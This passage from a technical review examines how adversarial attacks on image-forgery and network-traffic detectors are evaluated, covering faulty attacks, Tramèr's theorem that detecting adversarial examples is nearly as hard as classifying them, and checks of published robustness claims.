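| 75 | 0.366 | 0.305 | 20% | 29% |
| 90 | 0.396 | 0.329 | 20% | 40% |

The older attack overstated the classifier's security at every margin, and by more as the margin widened. It also overstated the two detectors' security by different amounts, so using it on both did not make the comparison fair. With finite differences, the combined classifier appears to take 20% less distortion to fool than the two-class detector at margin 90, but the gap is only 7% with the better attack.

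Lorch and colleagues attribute the improvement to DDN's continued search after its first success, rather than to the more accurate slope. When they put the new slope into the old attack, the distortion at margin 0 rose to 0.281, worse than either attack in the table. They suspect this happened because the new slope describes the effect of very small changes, while the old attack moves pixels by a whole level. The smooth slope mainly makes this continued search practical, because calculating it takes far less time than testing every pixel.

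The distortion recorded by an attack that stops at its first success therefore depends on how soon it succeeded, and may be more than was needed. Even the new figures are only upper limits, and a better search could lower them again.

### Attacks that did nothing

Some detectors appear robust because the attacks did not change the image. Gragnaniello and colleagues tested four detectors on image patches from nine cameras. One was a support vector machine with SPAM features, and another was Cozzolino and colleagues' network, which reproduces those features and then improves them by training. The attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by one level in the direction that increases the network's error.

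The table shows how many manipulated patches each detector still recognised after an attack on the Cozzolino network. Bayar and Xception are two other neural networks. Before the attack, all four detectors recognised at least 98.5% of the patches in every row.

| Manipulation | SPAM support vector machine | Bayar | Cozzolino (attacked) | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur | 32.6% | 32.7% | 32.2% | 32.8% |
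| Enlargement by 1.5 | 18.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| JPEG quality 70 | 0.2% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 17.2% |
| Median filter, 7 × 7 | 98.8% | 93.3% | 88.2% | 96.7% |

The attack probably left about a third of the blurred patches and a fifth of the enlarged ones unchanged, so every detector recognised them as before. Robustness is a less likely explanation for the blur and enlargement figures, because four detectors with very different designs would not normally resist the same attack at almost the same rate. An attack can leave a patch unchanged when a network's confidence is so high that the computer rounds its gradient to exactly zero, which gives the method no direction to follow.

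Gragnaniello and colleagues state that every attacked image had a mean squared error of 1. That would rule this out, unless they calculated the figure from the attack's setting rather than from the images. They interpret the 88.2% for median filtering as a sign that the network still performs well. The same fault could have contributed to that result, but we can't tell from the figure alone. Counting the changed pixels in each attacked image would show whether the fault occurred, and attacking the network's raw output instead of its error would usually restore the slope.

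### A network-traffic study where most attacks failed

In 2022, Nowroozi and colleagues built a neural-network version of the one-and-a-half-class classifier for network traffic. In their abstract, they report that one attack succeeded 99% of the time against the convolutional network and 0% of the time against the combined system. As the earlier table showed, most attacks aimed directly at the combined system also failed, but L-BFGS and the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded in 30% to 41% of cases on one data set.

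Those two results show that adversarial inputs exist for a large share of the examples. The other attacks failed because they didn't find these inputs, so their failures are weak evidence that the system is robust. Nowroozi and colleagues chose the default settings for several attacks because they considered them strong enough to fool the convolutional network alone. Attacking the whole system may require smaller steps, more iterations or a different quantity to maximise.

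Other figures also suggest that the settings mattered more than the defence:

- The basic iterative method succeeded in 0.2% of cases on the RIPE Atlas data and projected gradient descent in 10%, although the paper describes them as essentially the same method.
- One version of the saliency-map attack failed against the undefended convolutional network too, so its failure against the combined system says nothing about the defence.
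- Raising the Carlini and Wagner attack's confidence setting from 0 to 100 hardly changed its distortion or its success. The setting is meant to widen the safety margin, so these tests probably didn't explore wider margins at all.
- DeepFool's average largest change on RIPE Atlas was 255.1. If the values run from 0 to 255, as the other figures suggest, either the attack left the valid range or the table contains an error.

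DeepFool's result on the other data set, N-BaIoT, is the clearest sign of a faulty attack. Its largest change to any value averaged 255, the full range, yet only 0.2% of its attacks succeeded. An attacker who can change every value by any amount can replace the malicious example with a legitimate one. The combined system classified its unattacked test examples with 100% accuracy, so it would accept the replacement. Success should therefore approach 100% when changes have no effective limit, and an attack that still fails has a fault in its search.

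An evaluator can apply this argument to any detector by raising the distortion limit in steps and plotting the attack's success rate. The rate should never fall, because every image within a small limit is also within a larger one. It should eventually reach the share of authentic images that the detector accepts. If it levels off lower, the evaluator should repair the attack before drawing conclusions about the defence. This check needs a qualification for real network traffic, where a changed message must still do its harm. The attacks, as Nowroozi and colleagues describe them, didn't have to meet that condition.

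### Recent tests of generated-image detectors

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies only parts of this procedure. Jiang and colleagues attacked with full knowledge of the detector but at a fixed distortion limit, so their near-total success doesn't show the minimum distortion needed. Yumlembam and colleagues left the uncertainty scores out of their attack. RAID's ready-made images are useful for comparing detectors, but they can't replace an attack designed for a new detector.

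A detector that does well on ready-made adversarial images has therefore passed only a preliminary test.

### Why flagging is almost as hard as classifying

Designers often assume that detecting an attack is easier than classifying the attacked image correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that, if computing time is unlimited, the image changes a detector can withstand are at most twice as large as those a classifier can withstand.

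Take a detector that answers "authentic", "manipulated" or "flagged". It is robust at distance e for an image x if it classifies x correctly, and if every image within distance e of x gets either the correct answer or a flag. From this detector, one can build a classifier that never flags anything:

1. Give the detector the image z, which someone may have attacked. If it answers "authentic" or "manipulated", use that answer.
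2. If it flags z, search all images within distance e/2 of z for one that it doesn't flag, and use the answer for that image.

This classifier is correct for every z within distance e/2 of x. If the detector doesn't flag z, its label for z must be correct, because z is within e of x. If the detector flags z, the search will find an unflagged image, because x itself is unflagged and within e/2 of z. Any image y that the search finds is within e/2 of z, and z is within e/2 of x, so y is within e of x. Since the detector doesn't flag y, its label for y must be correct.

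The proof works for each image separately, so if the detector is robust at distance e for 90% of images, the classifier is robust at e/2 for at least 90%. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

The classifier is far too slow to be practical. If e allows a change of two grey levels per pixel, the classifier must search every way of changing each pixel by at most one level. For a patch of 512 × 512 pixels, the number of possibilities has about 125,000 digits. If e allows a change of only one level, the theorem is uninformative, because no other image with whole-number pixel values lies within half a level of z. The theorem is more informative when distortion is averaged over all the pixels, as in the experiments of Lorch and colleagues.

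### Checking published claims

The slow classifier is useful for checking claims even though nobody could run it. Tramèr used the published results of 14 detectors to calculate the robust accuracy that the slow classifier would have, then compared it with that of the best ordinary classifiers at half the distance. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the slow classifier would have been more robust than any known classifier.

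Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr subtracted the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors from 100%. For a detector by Raghuram and colleagues on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this gives 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. The table includes this result and five others, each labelled with the first author of the paper that introduced the detector.

| Detector | Images | Robust accuracy implied at half the distance | Best known classifier at half the distance |
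|---|---|---|---|
| Ma (2018) | Handwritten digits | At least 99% | 72% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Xu | ImageNet photographs | At least 67% | 54% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | At least 66% | 79% |

Roth's detector is one of the two whose claims passed the check. Some of the other 12, such as Feinman's, exceeded the best classifiers only slightly, so the comparison is weaker evidence against their claims. Xu's detector is feature squeezing, which Warren He and colleagues had already defeated.

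An implausible result doesn't prove that a claim is false. The slow classifier has unlimited time for its search, which might help. Tramèr doubts that it would, because robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power, and the slow classifier needs no more data than the detector. Defences with provable robustness also fit the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier guarantees 39% accuracy against changes of up to four levels, and a detector guarantees 37% against changes of up to eight.

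Weak testing probably explains most of the 12 claims. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Some had been tested against adaptive attacks, but probably not strong enough ones. Raghuram's detector even appeared to resist attacks that changed a handwritten digit by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. With changes that large, an attacker could simply substitute the other image.

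### When only forgeries come under attack

In Tramèr's theorem, the attacker can alter images of any class, but a forger alters only manipulated images. Suppose a detector accepts unattacked authentic images and never answers "authentic" for an image within distance e of a manipulated one. Treating every flagged image as "manipulated" turns the detector into an ordinary two-answer classifier that resists the forger up to distance e. Unlike the conversion in Tramèr's theorem, this one needs no search and does not halve the distance.

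A claim to flag attacked forgeries is then exactly as strong as a claim to classify them correctly. If a detector is claimed to flag or recognise 95% of attacked forgeries with 1% false alarms, an evaluator should compare it with ordinary detectors at the same distance and false alarm rate, not at half the distance. Tramèr's table can't be used for this comparison, because its classifiers had to withstand changes to images of every class.

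The shortcut of treating flagged images as manipulated fails if an attacker may also alter authentic photographs to discredit them. It would wrongly label those photographs as manipulated, which is what the attacker wants, so the slow search becomes necessary again.

The one-sided case also limits the robustness that an evaluator can claim for a detector. If the detector accepts an authentic photograph, it can't resist attacks that are allowed to change a forgery enough to turn it back into that photograph. Median filtering keeps the pixels aligned, so an evaluator can measure the change needed by comparing each filtered image with its original. If filtering changed an image by a typical 3 grey levels, a claim that the detector resists changes of 5 levels must be wrong for that image, even if the attack used in the test failed.
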